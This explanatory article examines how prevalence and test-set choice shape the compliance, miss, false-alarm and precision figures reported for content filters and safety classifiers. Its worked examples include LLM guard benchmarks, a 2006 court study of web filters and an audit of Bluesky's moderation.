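# How test distributions shape what compliance rates reveal about content filters and safety classifiers

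## What a compliance rate measures and why prevalence matters

A content filter is a program that allows or blocks each item before it reaches a user. Schools and libraries filter web pages, social media companies filter posts, and companies that offer language models (programs such as ChatGPT that write text in reply to a request) filter both requests and replies. Many of these filters use a safety classifier, a statistical model that sorts text into safe and unsafe, or into narrower classes such as hate speech and self-harm.

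A compliance rate is the share of test items for which a system's outcome obeys the rule. It depends as much on the test distribution, meaning how the tester chose the items and so how often each kind appears, as on the filter, though people tend to read it as a fact about the filter alone. The same filter can score 99.99% on random outputs and far lower on a set of hard cases, and a system with no filter can also score 99.99%.

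Most of the difficulty in interpreting a compliance rate comes from the rarity of forbidden outputs. An output is forbidden if the rule under test bars it from reaching the user, and prevalence is the share of forbidden items in a stated population. Prevalence was 7.2% in the data behind *TWGuard* (2026), a safety classifier for Taiwanese usage whose developers kept the natural mix of their material. Test sets often have a much higher prevalence. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) compared 14 classifiers on a collection that is 54.7% unsafe. Neither figure necessarily resembles the prevalence in a given product's deployment distribution, which is the mix of inputs and outputs the product handles in real use.

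### Three questions behind one percentage

"The filter is 99% compliant" could answer any of these questions:

- How often do forbidden outputs reach users?
- What share of the forbidden items does the filter let through?
- What share of the permitted items does the filter block?

The three rates have different denominators. The rate at which forbidden outputs reach users is a share of everything the system produces. The miss rate is the share of forbidden items that get through, and the false alarm rate is the share of permitted items that the filter blocks or flags. Testers can therefore measure the miss rate only on forbidden items and the false alarm rate only on permitted ones. A company can truthfully report that 99.999% of what its users see obeys the rule while its filter misses one forbidden item in ten and blocks thousands of harmless ones, as in the worked example below.

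The share of all outputs that are forbidden and reach the user equals the prevalence times the miss rate. For language models, *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) multiplies the share of harmful test requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in WildChat, a public set of about one million ChatGPT conversations. Models refused sexual requests and requests about violence or extremism at comparable rates, but the estimated frequency of sexual content was about ten times higher because users ask for it much more often.

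Many papers on language models use "compliance" to mean doing what a harmful request asks, which is the opposite of obeying the rule. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports a "Harmful Compliance Rate", and *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) reports as a bad outcome that models "complied 21% of the time". In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) use the abbreviation CR for both harmful and harmless requests in the same table. A version of Llama-3.1-8B has a CR of 0.02 on harmful requests, where lower is better, and 0.71 on harmless requests that merely sound harmful, where higher is better. If compliance means obeying the rule, the 0.02 becomes a compliance rate of 98%.

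### Why a share of the output space means little

Suppose a system can print any 8-digit code, and a rule forbids one of them. The system's output space (everything it could produce) contains 100 million codes. A tester who has the system print codes at random will find that it complies 99.999999% of the time, even though it has no filter.

Say the tester now collects 1,000 random outputs and every one passes. How much should that raise anyone's confidence that a filter is at work? The standard measure is the likelihood ratio: the probability of the result if the filter works, divided by the probability of the same result if there is no filter. With a perfect filter, 1,000 passes are certain. With no filter their probability is

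(1 − 0.00000001)^1000 ≈ 0.99999

and the likelihood ratio is therefore about 1.00001. Somebody who began by thinking it a coin toss whether the filter existed would end up at 50.00025%. The test cost 1,000 trials and taught almost nothing.

A user who asks for the code changes everything. Suppose that the unfiltered system, on request, hands the code over nine times out of ten. One request that fails to produce the code is then ten times as probable with a perfect filter as with none, and three independent requests that all fail give a likelihood ratio of 1,000. Random digits would need about 690 million passes to be worth as much. In general, if the chance of a violation per test item is *a* with the filter and *b* without it, then *n* independent passes have the likelihood ratio

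((1 − *a*) / (1 − *b*))^*n*

which stays close to 1 for as long as *n* times *b* is small. An informative test item is one on which a system without a working filter would probably fail. The three requests are evidence about plain requests, of course. A user might ask for the code backwards, or one digit at a time, and only trying those would show what happens.

The rate of violations is the sum of the probabilities of all the forbidden outputs, which depend on what people ask for and how the system tends to answer. It can therefore differ greatly from the share of the output space that the rule forbids, which counts every possible output equally. If one conversation in 10,000 contains a request for the code and the unfiltered system always outputs it, the prevalence is 1 in 10,000, which is 10,000 times the code's share of the output space. Counting outputs is even less useful for language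 models, because a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments allows 10^500 different strings of 100 fragments, and almost all of them are gibberish that would satisfy nearly any rule about content.

### The two-by-two table

Each item in a test is either forbidden or allowed, and the filter either blocks it or passes it, so four counts describe the filter's results. Suppose a system produces 1,000,000 outputs, of which 100 are forbidden. Its filter passes 10% of the forbidden outputs (the miss rate) and blocks 0.5% of the allowed ones (the false alarm rate).

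| | Filter blocks it | Filter lets it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Permitted | about 5,000 | about 994,900 | 999,900 |
| Total | about 5,090 | about 994,910 | 1,000,000 |

Ten forbidden outputs reach users. About 5,000 permitted outputs do not, so the filter blocks some 55 permitted outputs for each forbidden one that it stops. Precision is the share of flagged items that are in fact forbidden, here 90 out of about 5,090, or 1.8%. With π for the prevalence, *m* for the miss rate and *f* for the false alarm rate, the formula is

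precision = π(1 − *m*) / (π(1 − *m*) + (1 − π)*f*)

The numerator is the share of outputs that the filter blocks correctly, and the denominator adds the share it blocks wrongly. When π is small, 1 − π is close to 1, so even a small *f* can make the wrongly blocked share much larger than the correctly blocked share.

This is the base-rate problem, which is much older than language models. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) traces it to Bar-Hillel's 1980 work on the base-rate fallacy, and cites Hand (2009) and Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) for later treatments in classifier evaluation. Its best-known application to automatic detection comes from computer security. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) imagined a small computer installation that logs 1,000,000 records a day and suffers two attempted break-ins, each leaving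 traces in ten records, for a prevalence of 2 in 100,000. If a detector flagged all 20 of these records and raised a false alarm on only 1 in 100,000 of the others, a third of its alarms would still be false. With a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be real.

Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate, rather than the detection rate, is what limits such a system. In his example, lowering the detection rate from 100% to 70% only reduces precision from 66% to 58%. The journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), also considers the people who respond to the alarms. He knew of no experiments on this in computer security, but studies of operators in power stations and paper mills led him to think that most people would lose all faith in a device whose alarms are wrong half the time.

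He also noticed the reverse problem, which matters more for compliance rates. If attacks are rare, a detector is almost always right when it raises no alarm, however bad it is. Likewise, if forbidden outputs are rare, nearly all the outputs that get through a filter obey the rule, whatever its miss rate. In the million-output example, 99.999% of them do. If the filter caught nothing, 99.99% would. Ten times as many forbidden outputs would then reach users, but a report that rounds to one decimal would show both rates as 100.0%.

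### The filter that does nothing

Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are right, and it is what people usually understand by "99.5% correct". The filter in the example makes about 5,010 wrong decisions in a million, so its accuracy is 99.5%. A filter that lets everything through makes only 100 wrong decisions, so its accuracy is higher, at 99.99%.

Any compliance or accuracy figure should therefore appear next to this do-nothing baseline. A filter changes the outcome only for the items it flags, gaining one right decision for each correct flag and losing one for each false alarm. So it is more accurate than doing nothing exactly when its precision, the share of its flags that are correct, exceeds 50%. The filter in the example passes that threshold once prevalence exceeds roughly 1 in 180.

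It would be silly to conclude that the company should switch the filter off. Without it 100 forbidden outputs reach users, with it 10. Accuracy treats a leaked forbidden output and a needlessly blocked recipe as one error each, and few people would weigh them that way. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, a comparison of language models and dedicated classifiers as content moderators, puts the weighting into a formula:

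cost = (1 − π)*f* + πλ*m*

Here λ is the number of false alarms that are together as bad as one miss. The example filter and no filter do equal harm when λ is about 56. The filter is therefore worth keeping for anyone who thinks a forbidden output that reaches a user is at least 56 times as bad as a blocked permitted one. The ratio might be far higher for instructions that help someone make a weapon, but it might not be for swear words.

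Hu finds that the moderator with the lowest weighted error changes with prevalence. With equal weights on the two types of error, it is Qwen2.5-32B, but when 5% or less of the content is harmful, it is OLMo-2-7B, which misses 54% of harmful items and has a false alarm rate of only 10%. The comparison includes only models. Under the same formula, with equal weights and 5% prevalence, a do-nothing filter that never flags anything has a weighted error of 0.05, compared with about 0.12 for OLMo.

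### What changes on a test set full of forbidden items

If only 100 outputs in a million are forbidden, testers would rarely see a filter fail in ordinary use, so they build an enriched test set, which has many more forbidden or difficult items than real use does. About half the items in each of Hu's seven benchmarks are harmful, because a model that flags everything would look perfect on a set with only harmful items. Testing on both kinds of content also showed that models err in opposite ways, which overall accuracy conceals. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless content and missed 8% of the harmful content, while OLMo did nearly the reverse.

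But the summary figures from such a set belong to that set. Here is the example filter, with its miss rate of 10% and false alarm rate of 0.5% held fixed, at three prevalences:

| | 1 in 10,000 forbidden | 7.2% forbidden | Half forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the filter | 99.5% | 98.8% | 94.75% |
| Accuracy of doing nothing | 99.99% | 92.8% | 50% |
| Precision | 1.8% | 93.3% | 99.4% |

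As forbidden items become more common, a filter's accuracy falls and its precision rises from very low to nearly perfect, even though the filter itself stays the same. A vendor can correctly report 99.4% precision on a test set in which half the items are forbidden, but for a customer with 1 forbidden item in 10,000, 98 out of 100 flags will be wrong.

Results from Harsh and colleagues resemble a natural experiment on prevalence. Part of their collection carries automatic toxicity scores, and they tried different cut-offs for counting a text as unsafe. At the lowest cut-off, 90.6% of all items counted as unsafe and the classifier Qwen Guard had a precision of 96.5%. At the highest, 24.5% counted as unsafe and the precision was 33.8%. Their figures imply that Qwen Guard flagged about two thirds of the items at every cut-off, so only the labels changed. The comparison does not isolate the effect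 of prevalence, because a higher cut-off also leaves the more blatant texts in the unsafe group, and the miss rate fell from 29% to 8%. Still, precision fell as much as the formula predicts.

A filter that flags everything, the opposite of the do-nothing filter, scores well when a test contains few permitted items. Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, tested a Polish safety classifier on a set in which 505 of 520 texts concern crime. They scored it partly by micro F1, which pools all the labelling decisions and combines precision with the share of forbidden items that the classifier catches. On the 333 texts of the final comparison, their classifier scored 0.929 and its main rival 0.903, while a program that answers "crime" to every input scores 0.910. The settings that gave their classifier its best results also made it flag crime in 100% of safe texts. Górski and colleagues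 also published a version with settings refitted on data that included safe texts. This reduced the false alarm rate to 5.5%, but the average score over the five harm categories on the crime-heavy set fell from 0.700 to 0.496.

One can estimate a filter's precision in real use by measuring its miss rate and false alarm rate on an enriched set and putting them into the precision formula with a realistic prevalence. This assumes that the forbidden items in the test are as hard to catch as the ones in real use, and that the permitted items are as easy to confuse with them. A filter's miss rate depends on the kind of forbidden item. Qwen Guard caught all 103 items that Harsh and colleagues took from one benchmark of harmful requests, HarmBench, but only 55% of the 154 from another, StrongREJECT. Both groups are entirely unsafe, so prevalence can't explain the gap. The false alarm rate likewise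 depends on the kind of permitted item. Qwen Guard wrongly flagged about 46% of the safe texts in that study, but all the safe texts came from the collection with toxicity scores, where a text just below the cut-off counts as safe. It would presumably flag a smaller share of ordinary requests for recipes and spreadsheet formulas.

A random sample of real traffic avoids this difficulty for false alarms. *Bielik Guard* (2026) compares several classifiers on 3,000 random prompts from Polish users. HerBERT-PL-Guard flagged 6.87% of the prompts, and 31.55% of those flags were correct, which works out to 65 correct flags out of 206. The reported "false positive rate" of 4.70% is the other 141 flags divided by all 3,000 prompts, whereas the usual definition divides by permitted prompts only. The two rates barely differ when nearly all prompts are permitted, but the denominator is still worth checking,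 because dividing by all prompts would halve the rate on a test set where half the prompts are forbidden.

A single precision figure can mislead when the true prevalence is uncertain. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends reporting precision across the plausible base rates. In its hypothetical deployment of 100,000 interactions, a defence that stops 90% of attacks and allows 99.9% of ordinary interactions has a precision of 47.4% when one interaction in a thousand is an attack. If only one in ten thousand is an attack, the same formula gives about 8%.

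### The rule of three

Suppose a tester draws a random sample of 1,000 outputs, picking them from a stated population with known probabilities and without regard to difficulty, and finds no violations. This doesn't show that the failure rate is zero, so the tester still needs to estimate how high it could be.

Statisticians in medicine met this question early, because surgeons like to report series of operations without a single disaster. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, credit the standard answer to Louis in 1981 and to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, whose 1983 article in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* asked "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" The derivation takes a few lines. If each item fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that *n* items all pass is (1 − *p*)^*n*.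 The largest *p* that still leaves this outcome a 5% chance satisfies

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.0. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Under the rule of three, if no failures occur in *n* trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule for *n* above 30, though even at 20 it gives 15%, close to the exact 14%. The paper applies it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel. The data were compatible with a true risk as high as 4 in 1,000 in one series and 12 in 100 in another.

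The number 3 in the rule also sets a likelihood ratio, since a run of 3/*b* clean outputs is about 20 times as probable under a perfect filter as under a system that fails at rate *b*. For the 8-digit code, such a run would take 300 million random numbers, three times as many as there are 8-digit codes.

Tests of filters routinely break the rule's assumptions. The trials have to be independent, and 1,000 replies to ten slightly reworded prompts are much closer to ten trials than to 1,000. Every trial also needs the same chance of failure, which holds if the tester draws at random from one population. The bound then applies only to that population, not to next year's users or to people who search for inputs that break the system, as adversarial testers do. The tester should fix *n* in advance, or at least not stop the moment the record looks good. Finally, the judge, the person or model that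 decides whether an output is a violation, has to recognise violations, because each one the judge misses counts as a pass.

Even when all of this holds, the bound is weak. A clean run of 1,000 random outputs shows that the failure rate is probably below 0.3%, or 30 in 10,000. In the million-output example, the prevalence before any filtering was only 1 in 10,000, so a system with no filter would pass such an audit about nine times in ten. To show with the same confidence that fewer than 10 forbidden outputs per million reach users, a tester needs 300,000 random outputs without a violation. A filter whose true rate is exactly 10 per million would produce such a run only one time in twenty.

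Winkler and colleagues raise a different objection to the rule of three, based on Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, a statement of what one believed before seeing the data, and uses the data to revise it. In their example, taken from Hanley and Lippman-Hand, an older contrast agent for X-rays causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new agent has caused none in 167. The rule of three puts the upper bound for the new agent at 1.8%, twelve times the known risk of the old one. They argue that nobody who knew anything about contrast agents would take a risk of 1.8% seriously, and with a prior centred on the old agent's risk they get a bound of 0.11% instead. This bound depends heavily on the prior. They show that even priors that statisticians regard as neutral give very different bounds when the data contain no failures, from almost zero to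 1.8% in this example. An auditor and a vendor could in good faith hold very different priors about a filter. That seems a reason to publish the sample size and the rule-of-three bound first and let readers add their own beliefs, although the objection is sound when someone has to make a decision from the result.

*The First Positive* (Smith, Winkler and Fryback, 2000) also objects that a cautious bound can mislead when it is used in a further calculation. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives, for a disorder with a prevalence of 1 in 250,000. A false alarm rate of exactly zero would make the diagnosis certain, while a rate of 1 in 13,000 makes it 4.9% probable. (If the test catches only 90% of true cases, the probability falls to 4.5%, so misses hardly matter here.) Using the rule-of-three upper bound of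 3 in 13,000 brings the probability under 2%. That bound is cautious about the test's accuracy, but it errs towards understating the baby's risk, which is the unsafe direction. An auditor who uses the upper bound of a filter's false alarm rate to calculate its precision will likewise understate how many of its flags are right.

### A million outputs for a hundred failures

The rule of three concerns how often anything goes wrong, but measuring the miss rate requires a sample that contains forbidden items. At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 outputs contains none about 90% of the time, and a sample of 10,000 contains one on average and none about 37% of the time. To find 100 forbidden items, someone has to judge about a million outputs, including the ones the filter passed, because that is where the misses are. At 30 seconds each, this takes more than 8,000 hours, or about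 four years of full-time work for one person.

If a random sample of a million outputs contains 100 forbidden items and the filter misses 10 of them, the estimated miss rate is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 5% to 18%. The precision of this estimate depends on the number of forbidden items in the test, not the total number of outputs. The false alarm rate needs a much smaller sample, since 10,000 random outputs would already contain around 50 false alarms. Random samples of ordinary use are therefore good for measuring how much permitted material a filter blocks, but they must be very large to measure what it misses. To avoid this, testers enrich their sets with forbidden items, draw suspicious items more often and weight them back to their true share, or use importance sampling, a more general form of this reweighting for very rare events.

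## Web filters tested on random pages for a US court in 2006

In 1998 the US Congress passed the Child Online Protection Act, under which commercial websites could be fined up to $50,000, and their owners jailed for up to six months, for letting anyone under 17 see sexual material "harmful to minors". A site had a defence if it asked visitors for a credit card number or some other proof of age. The trial judge, Lowell Reed (2007), recounts in *American Civil Liberties Union v. Gonzales* that the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and a group of web publishers sued the day after the president signed the law, and that the courts blocked it before anyone could enforce it. In 2004 the Supreme Court sent the case back for a trial. One of the main questions was whether filters that parents install at home would protect children at least as well as the law while restricting adults less. The government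 had to prove that they would not.

The Department of Justice therefore needed evidence on how well filters work, preferably evidence that they work badly. It commissioned a study for which Philip Stark, a statistician at Berkeley, designed the experiments, drew the random samples and analysed the data. Stark apologises for the "stale data" from 2005 and 2006 in his lecture notes on the case, *The Child Online Protection Act and Internet Content Filtering*. The figures are too old to judge a filter on sale now, but they are still useful because Stark ran the same filters on four different populations of web pages and got four different results.

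### Four populations of pages

A search engine's index is its list of web pages. Stark drew 50,000 pages at random from Google's index in 2006 and about a million from the index of Microsoft's search engine, MSN, in 2005. He calls these the pages that users might find. An index counts every page once, whether or not anybody visits it, just as an output space counts every output once.

To sample the pages that users find, the department subpoenaed a week of search queries from AOL, MSN and Yahoo, about 1.3 billion in all. Stark took a stratified random sample of the queries, dividing them into groups and sampling at random from each, and collected the first ten results for each sampled query. The last population was the pages that users find most often. It consisted of the first ten results for the 685 most popular queries over three months, as listed by Wordtracker, a company that sells lists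 of popular queries. He weighted the results in both search populations by how often people had made each search.

The test data include no Google searches. The department had asked Google for a million queries and a million web addresses, but the company refused, citing trade secrets, and a judge narrowed the request, the Associated Press reported in November 2006. Google handed over only pages from its index.

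A team led by Paul Mewett at CRA International, a consulting firm, then tried to open and categorise a large share of these pages by hand. Of the 68,150 pages the team tried, 63,105 worked. The team found no nudity and no reference to sex in 60,833 of them and classed 1,382 as adult entertainment. The other 890 fell in between and included pages that show genitals in an artistic or educational context. The team ran 15 filters or filter settings on the adult pages and on random samples of the 60,833 clean ones.

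The in-between pages are few, but they matter for measuring false alarms. A filter presumably makes more mistakes on a page about contraception than on one about lawnmowers, but Stark drew his clean test pages only from those with no reference to sex. Several of the plaintiffs published sexual health advice, so the study's false alarm rates are weak evidence of how filters would have treated their sites.

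### One filter, four sets of results

Adult pages made up 1.1% of each index, 1.7% of the results of ordinary searches and 14.1% of the results of popular searches. The strictest filter in the study was AOL's, on its Mature Teen setting. The table below shows its results, with the last column calculated from the other three.

| Population | Adult pages | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Clean pages blocked per adult page blocked |
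|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google index | 1.1% | 8.9% | 22.6% | 22.3 |
| MSN index | 1.1% | 8.6% | 23.6% | 23.2 |
| AOL, MSN and Yahoo searches | 1.7% | 6.2% | 12.5% | 7.7 |
| Most popular searches | 14.1% | 1.3% | 19.6% | 1.2 |

To see where the last column comes from, take 100,000 pages from the Google index. About 1,100 are adult, and the filter blocks 1,002 of them. It also blocks 22.6% of the 98,900 others, or roughly 22,350 pages, which makes 22.3 clean pages for each adult one. Stark himself gives 22 to 23 for the indexes, 7.6 for ordinary searches and about 1.1 for popular ones. Rounding explains the difference between 7.6 and 7.7. It does not explain the last figure, because no values that round to the published percentages bring the ratio below 1.2. (Reed's ruling also has 22.3% where Stark's notes have 22.6% for false alarms in the Google index. None of this changes the picture.)

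The ratio falls by a factor of about 18 from the Google index to the popular searches. The higher prevalence of adult pages accounts for a factor of nearly 15, and the filter's lower error rates for only about 1.25. In ordinary searches, adult pages are only slightly more common than in the index, and most of the improvement comes from the false alarm rate, which drops by almost half.

Mature Teen blocked more clean pages than adult pages in every population, so its precision was always below 50% and its accuracy was always lower than with no filter. Even on popular searches, it classified about 83% of pages correctly, compared with 86% for no filter. A parent trying to keep pornography from a young child would probably care less about accuracy than about how many adult pages got through. These made up about 1 in 1,000 of all pages in the Google index and 1.8 in 1,000 for popular searches.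 The proportion was highest for popular searches, even though the filter's miss rate was lowest there, because adult pages were much more common.

Norton's filter, on its default setting, had the opposite trade-off. It missed 60.2% of the adult pages in the Google index and 54.9% in MSN's, but blocked only 1.4% and 0.7% of the clean ones. It missed 42.1% of the adult pages in the results of ordinary searches, but only 9.9% in those of popular searches. Stark's data could therefore support saying that the same filter misses most pornography or that it catches 90% of it, depending on which pages were tested.

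All 15 filters and settings missed a smaller share of adult pages in the popular searches than in the indexes. This may be because, according to testimony Reed accepted, filter companies went through lists of the most popular websites to make sure their products covered the pages children were most likely to reach. They were more likely to overlook an obscure adult page in an index.

False alarm rates mostly moved the other way, and were higher on popular searches than in the Google index for 12 of the 15 filters. SafeEyes's rate, for instance, rose from 3.3% to 16.5%. This is probably because many popular queries were about sex (37% of popular searches returned at least one adult page), so even the clean results shared words with the adult ones. If so, the clean pages from these searches were harder for a filter to recognise as clean, and AOL's results, which moved slightly in the opposite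 direction, are unrepresentative of the rest.

Some of these figures rest on very few pages. Stark's team categorised about 10,000 working pages from the Google index and found only about 110 adult ones, so AOL's 8.9% miss rate comes from about ten missed pages. Stark's conservative lower limit for that rate, at 95% confidence, is 5.6%. The difference between 8.9% in the index and 6.2% in ordinary searches could easily be chance. The fall to 1.3% in popular searches is much harder to explain by chance, because that figure comes from a full count of the results for those queries.

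### Pages found by searching for "free adult sex"

Lorrie Cranor, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, testified for the ACLU's side that filters generally block about 95% of sexually explicit material. Stark reviewed six sources that the plaintiffs' expert had cited and classed four as convenience samples, meaning that the testers used whatever pages were easy to get. He was the other side's witness, so his summary is not a neutral review. In 2001 a company called eTesting Labs found its pages by typing "free adult sex" into Google, and the next year it added pages from DMOZ, a web directory. A study for NetAlert, an Australian body, chose pages to fill quotas and used at most 30.

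The objection is still strong. A page that ranks highly for "free adult sex" describes itself as pornography in plain English, and its owners want visitors, so it is about as easy to block as any page could be. The closest match in Stark's data is the population of popular searches, where 10 of the 15 filters and settings blocked at least 95% of adult pages. None did in the indexes or in ordinary searches. Cranor's figure may fairly describe how filters handle the pornography that is easiest to find. The 30 pages were also too few to show much about any one filter. Even if they had been a random sample and a filter had blocked all of them, a miss rate of 10% would still have been plausible by the rule of three.

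A convenience sample can also give an accurate estimate. Matthew Zook, a geographer who testified for the plaintiffs, estimated how many adult websites were foreign. By Stark's account, Zook drew on a handful of adult site listings and a web directory, and his database classified yahoo.com and all of co.uk as pornographic. Yet his estimate that 58% of free adult sites were foreign was close to the 56% that Stark found for adult pages in the Google index. Without the random sample, nobody would have had much reason to trust Zook's estimate.

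Researchers can find out whether a filter makes a certain kind of mistake without a random sample. For *Empirical Analysis of Google SafeSearch* (2003), Edelman ran about 2,500 searches with Google's filter for its own search results on and off. The filter removed 15,796 different addresses. Some were clearly removed by mistake, including the Library of Congress's site for legislation and the sites of the Israeli prime minister's office and the National Middle School Association. Edelman also found a cause for some of the omissions. SafeSearch dropped pages if Google had no stored copy of them, and about 27% of the missing addresses had none.

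Edelman chose his search terms, by his own account, "in ad hoc fashion", so his count cannot be used to estimate the false alarm rate for Google's users. His rates for particular groups of searches also need careful interpretation. Among searches for American states and their capitals, 98% lost at least one of their first 100 results. If the filter dropped pages independently of one another, it would need to drop only 4% of them to produce that figure.

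### How each side used the figures

The ACLU welcomed the results of Stark's study, which was meant to help defeat it in court. "Filters are more than 90 percent effective, according to Stark," its lawyer Chris Hansen told the Associated Press during the trial. The AOL filter did block more than 90% of adult pages in every population, as did most filters on popular searches. But no other filter reached 90% in the indexes, where the next best one missed 12.4% of adult pages.

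On appeal, the government's lawyers argued that the best filter achieved its low miss rate only by blocking more than a fifth of the web, and that the less a filter missed, the more clean pages it blocked. That pattern generally held, but there were large exceptions. In the Google index, SafeEyes missed 16.2% of adult pages and blocked 3.3% of clean ones, while MSN's Teen setting missed 17.7% and blocked 21.9%. Both sides led with AOL, which made the tradeoff between catching adult pages and allowing clean ones look more severe than it was.

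The ACLU was more critical of false alarms outside the courtroom. After the ACLU won the case, the ACLU of Northern California published an explanation by Hansen of when filters work, which warned that some could wrongly block as much as 20% of all internet content. The two positions are compatible, since the ACLU objected to filters that governments imposed but not to those that parents chose for themselves. Still, they show how the rate that people quote depends on what they are arguing against.

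Reed agreed with the ACLU that missing sexual material was a worse error than blocking other pages. He reasoned that the law was meant to keep children away from sexual material, and that a parent could always add a wrongly blocked site to a list of permitted ones. The government replied on appeal that parents might never learn what the filter had blocked. Reed also declined to rely on the study's false alarm rates, because Mewett had not always managed to restrict a filter to sexual material. For example, AOL's Mature Teen setting was also supposed to block violent content. When it correctly blocked a violent page with no sexual content, the block was counted in the study as a false alarm.

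That objection to the labels is sound. It doesn't affect the miss rates, and its effect on the false alarm rates is unclear. ContentProtect blocked 6.4% of clean results from ordinary searches on its default setting and none on the team's custom setting, so this kind of mismatch could matter a good deal. But violence probably doesn't account for AOL's 22.6%, because more than one in five random web pages would have to be violent.

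On 22 March 2007 Reed struck the law down and permanently barred the government from enforcing it. He concluded that filters restricted less speech than the law and were at least as effective, and that even the government's study showed that all but the worst filters were "far more effective" than the law would be. He also found the law too vague and too broad, so his decision did not rest only on the filter statistics. An appeals court agreed in July 2008, in an opinion reproduced in the Department of Justice's *Appendix to the Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2008). *ACLU v. Gonzales* (2009), a blog post on the ruling, explains that Reed's decision became final when the Supreme Court refused to hear the case.

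### Which pages stand for a child's exposure?

The sharpest argument over populations was about how many adult pages were foreign, not about filter errors. Reed held that the law did not apply to foreign websites. Of the adult pages in the Google index, 55.8% were on foreign servers, so Hansen could say that the law would be "substantially less than 50 percent effective". But of the adult pages that ordinary searches returned, only 11.6% were foreign. Reed dismissed the second figure as irrelevant. He wrote that the index was the better guide to how many explicit sites were foreign, while search results showed only how often searches return explicit pages.

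This correctly answers the question of how many such sites exist. But children don't encounter web pages at random, and how often a search returns pornography seems much closer to what worried Congress. Reed noted that filters work well partly because people frequently view only a small fraction of the web. When he summed up the case for filters, he cited their best results, success rates of nearly 99%, which came from the popular searches and not from the population he had used to measure the law's reach.

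Did it matter to the outcome? Stark's figures allow a rough check. Suppose that every American site had obeyed the law perfectly and that no child had ever got past an age check. The law would then have stopped a share of adult pages equal to the American share, and one can count how many of the 15 filters and settings stopped more:

| Population | Adult pages on American sites | Filters that blocked a larger share |
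|---|---|---|
| Google index | 44.2% | 13 of 15 |
| MSN index | 56.7% | 10 of 15 |
| AOL, MSN and Yahoo searches | 88.4% | 4 of 15 |
| Most popular searches | 87.4% | 14 of 15 |

The law outperforms most filters only on ordinary searches, and even that result assumes perfect compliance, which was never likely. Reed found that many minors could get a payment card and that the government had brought fewer than 20 prosecutions for obscenity alone between 2000 and 2005. The comparison also overstates the filters' protection by assuming that every family has one. The government said on appeal that about half of families with children online did not, and miss rates measured with a filter on don't apply to those children.

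Ordinary searches are probably the best of the four populations for judging a child's everyday exposure, but they are far from ideal because the queries came from users of all ages and nobody sampled children's searches separately. Children also reach pages through links and friends. Stark's figures for whole searches are still more useful for this purpose than those for single pages. About 6% of ordinary searches returned at least one adult page among the first ten results. AOL's filter apparently let one or more through in 15.6% of those searches, or a little under 1% of all searches. At that rate, a child who made 20 searches a day, for the same things as everybody else, would have come across an adult result about once every five days. With Norton's default setting, it would have been more than once every two days.

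The index is the more relevant population for a teenager who is trying to find pornography. He needs only one page that the filter has missed, and he can keep going past the tenth result to more obscure pages, where every filter in the study did worse. Norton's default setting would have let through more than half of the adult pages in either index.

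## Social media moderation measured on flagged posts and on random posts

Stark could run 15 filters and settings on the same pages because anyone could buy the filters and open the pages. A social network's moderation system runs inside the company, and outsiders rarely learn which posts it acted on. Bluesky, a network with nearly 40 million users, is an exception because it publishes all new posts in one public stream and its moderation labels in another. Some labels, such as "porn" and "threat", make the app hide a post by default, others put a warning in front of it, and a few leave it visible.

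In *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) audited Bluesky's moderation during 2025 using 1,000 posts that Bluesky had labelled and 1,000 posts drawn at random from the full stream. Two of them judged each post safe or unsafe under Bluesky's own policies, and a third settled disagreements. They judged 837 of the labelled posts unsafe, so Bluesky's precision on that sample was 0.837. They found 27 unsafe posts in the random sample, and Bluesky had labelled 6 of them, so its recall (one minus the miss rate) was 0.222.

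Bluesky's labels were mostly right, but it had missed more than three quarters of the unsafe posts in the random sample. The auditors could not have learned this from the labelled posts, which would have looked the same however many unsafe posts Bluesky had missed. To find misses, a tester has to check posts without labels.

### What 27 unsafe posts can show

The recall figure is based on only the 27 unsafe posts among the 1,000 sampled. Bluesky caught six of them, which gives an exact 95% confidence interval for recall of about 9% to 42%, so it could be missing from 58% to 91% of unsafe posts. Narrowing the interval to five percentage points either way would take around 270 unsafe posts, which would require a random sample of about 10,000.

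Singh and colleagues took 111 or 112 posts from each of nine labels, which let them compare the labels but means the overall precision figure doesn't reflect how often Bluesky uses each one. Of the labels Bluesky applied from these nine, about 71% were "porn" and about 2% were "rude". The annotators agreed with all 111 of the "porn" labels but only 51% of the "rude" ones. Weighting each label's precision by how often Bluesky applied it gives an overall precision of about 95%.

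Bluesky's public log also helps estimate recall without anyone having to read more posts. Bluesky labelled about 1.04% of all posts between March and December 2025, but only 0.6% of the random sample had a label, a difference easily explained by chance in a sample of this size. If 95% of labelled posts are unsafe, Bluesky caught unsafe posts amounting to about 1.0% of the stream. The 21 unsafe posts it missed in the sample suggest that it missed another 2.1%. Recall is then 1.0 / (1.0 + 2.1), or about 32%, which is still poor but is a better estimate than 22%. The interval is roughly 24% to 43% if only the number of missed posts is uncertain. The calculation is rough because the log also counts some spam labels and takedowns.

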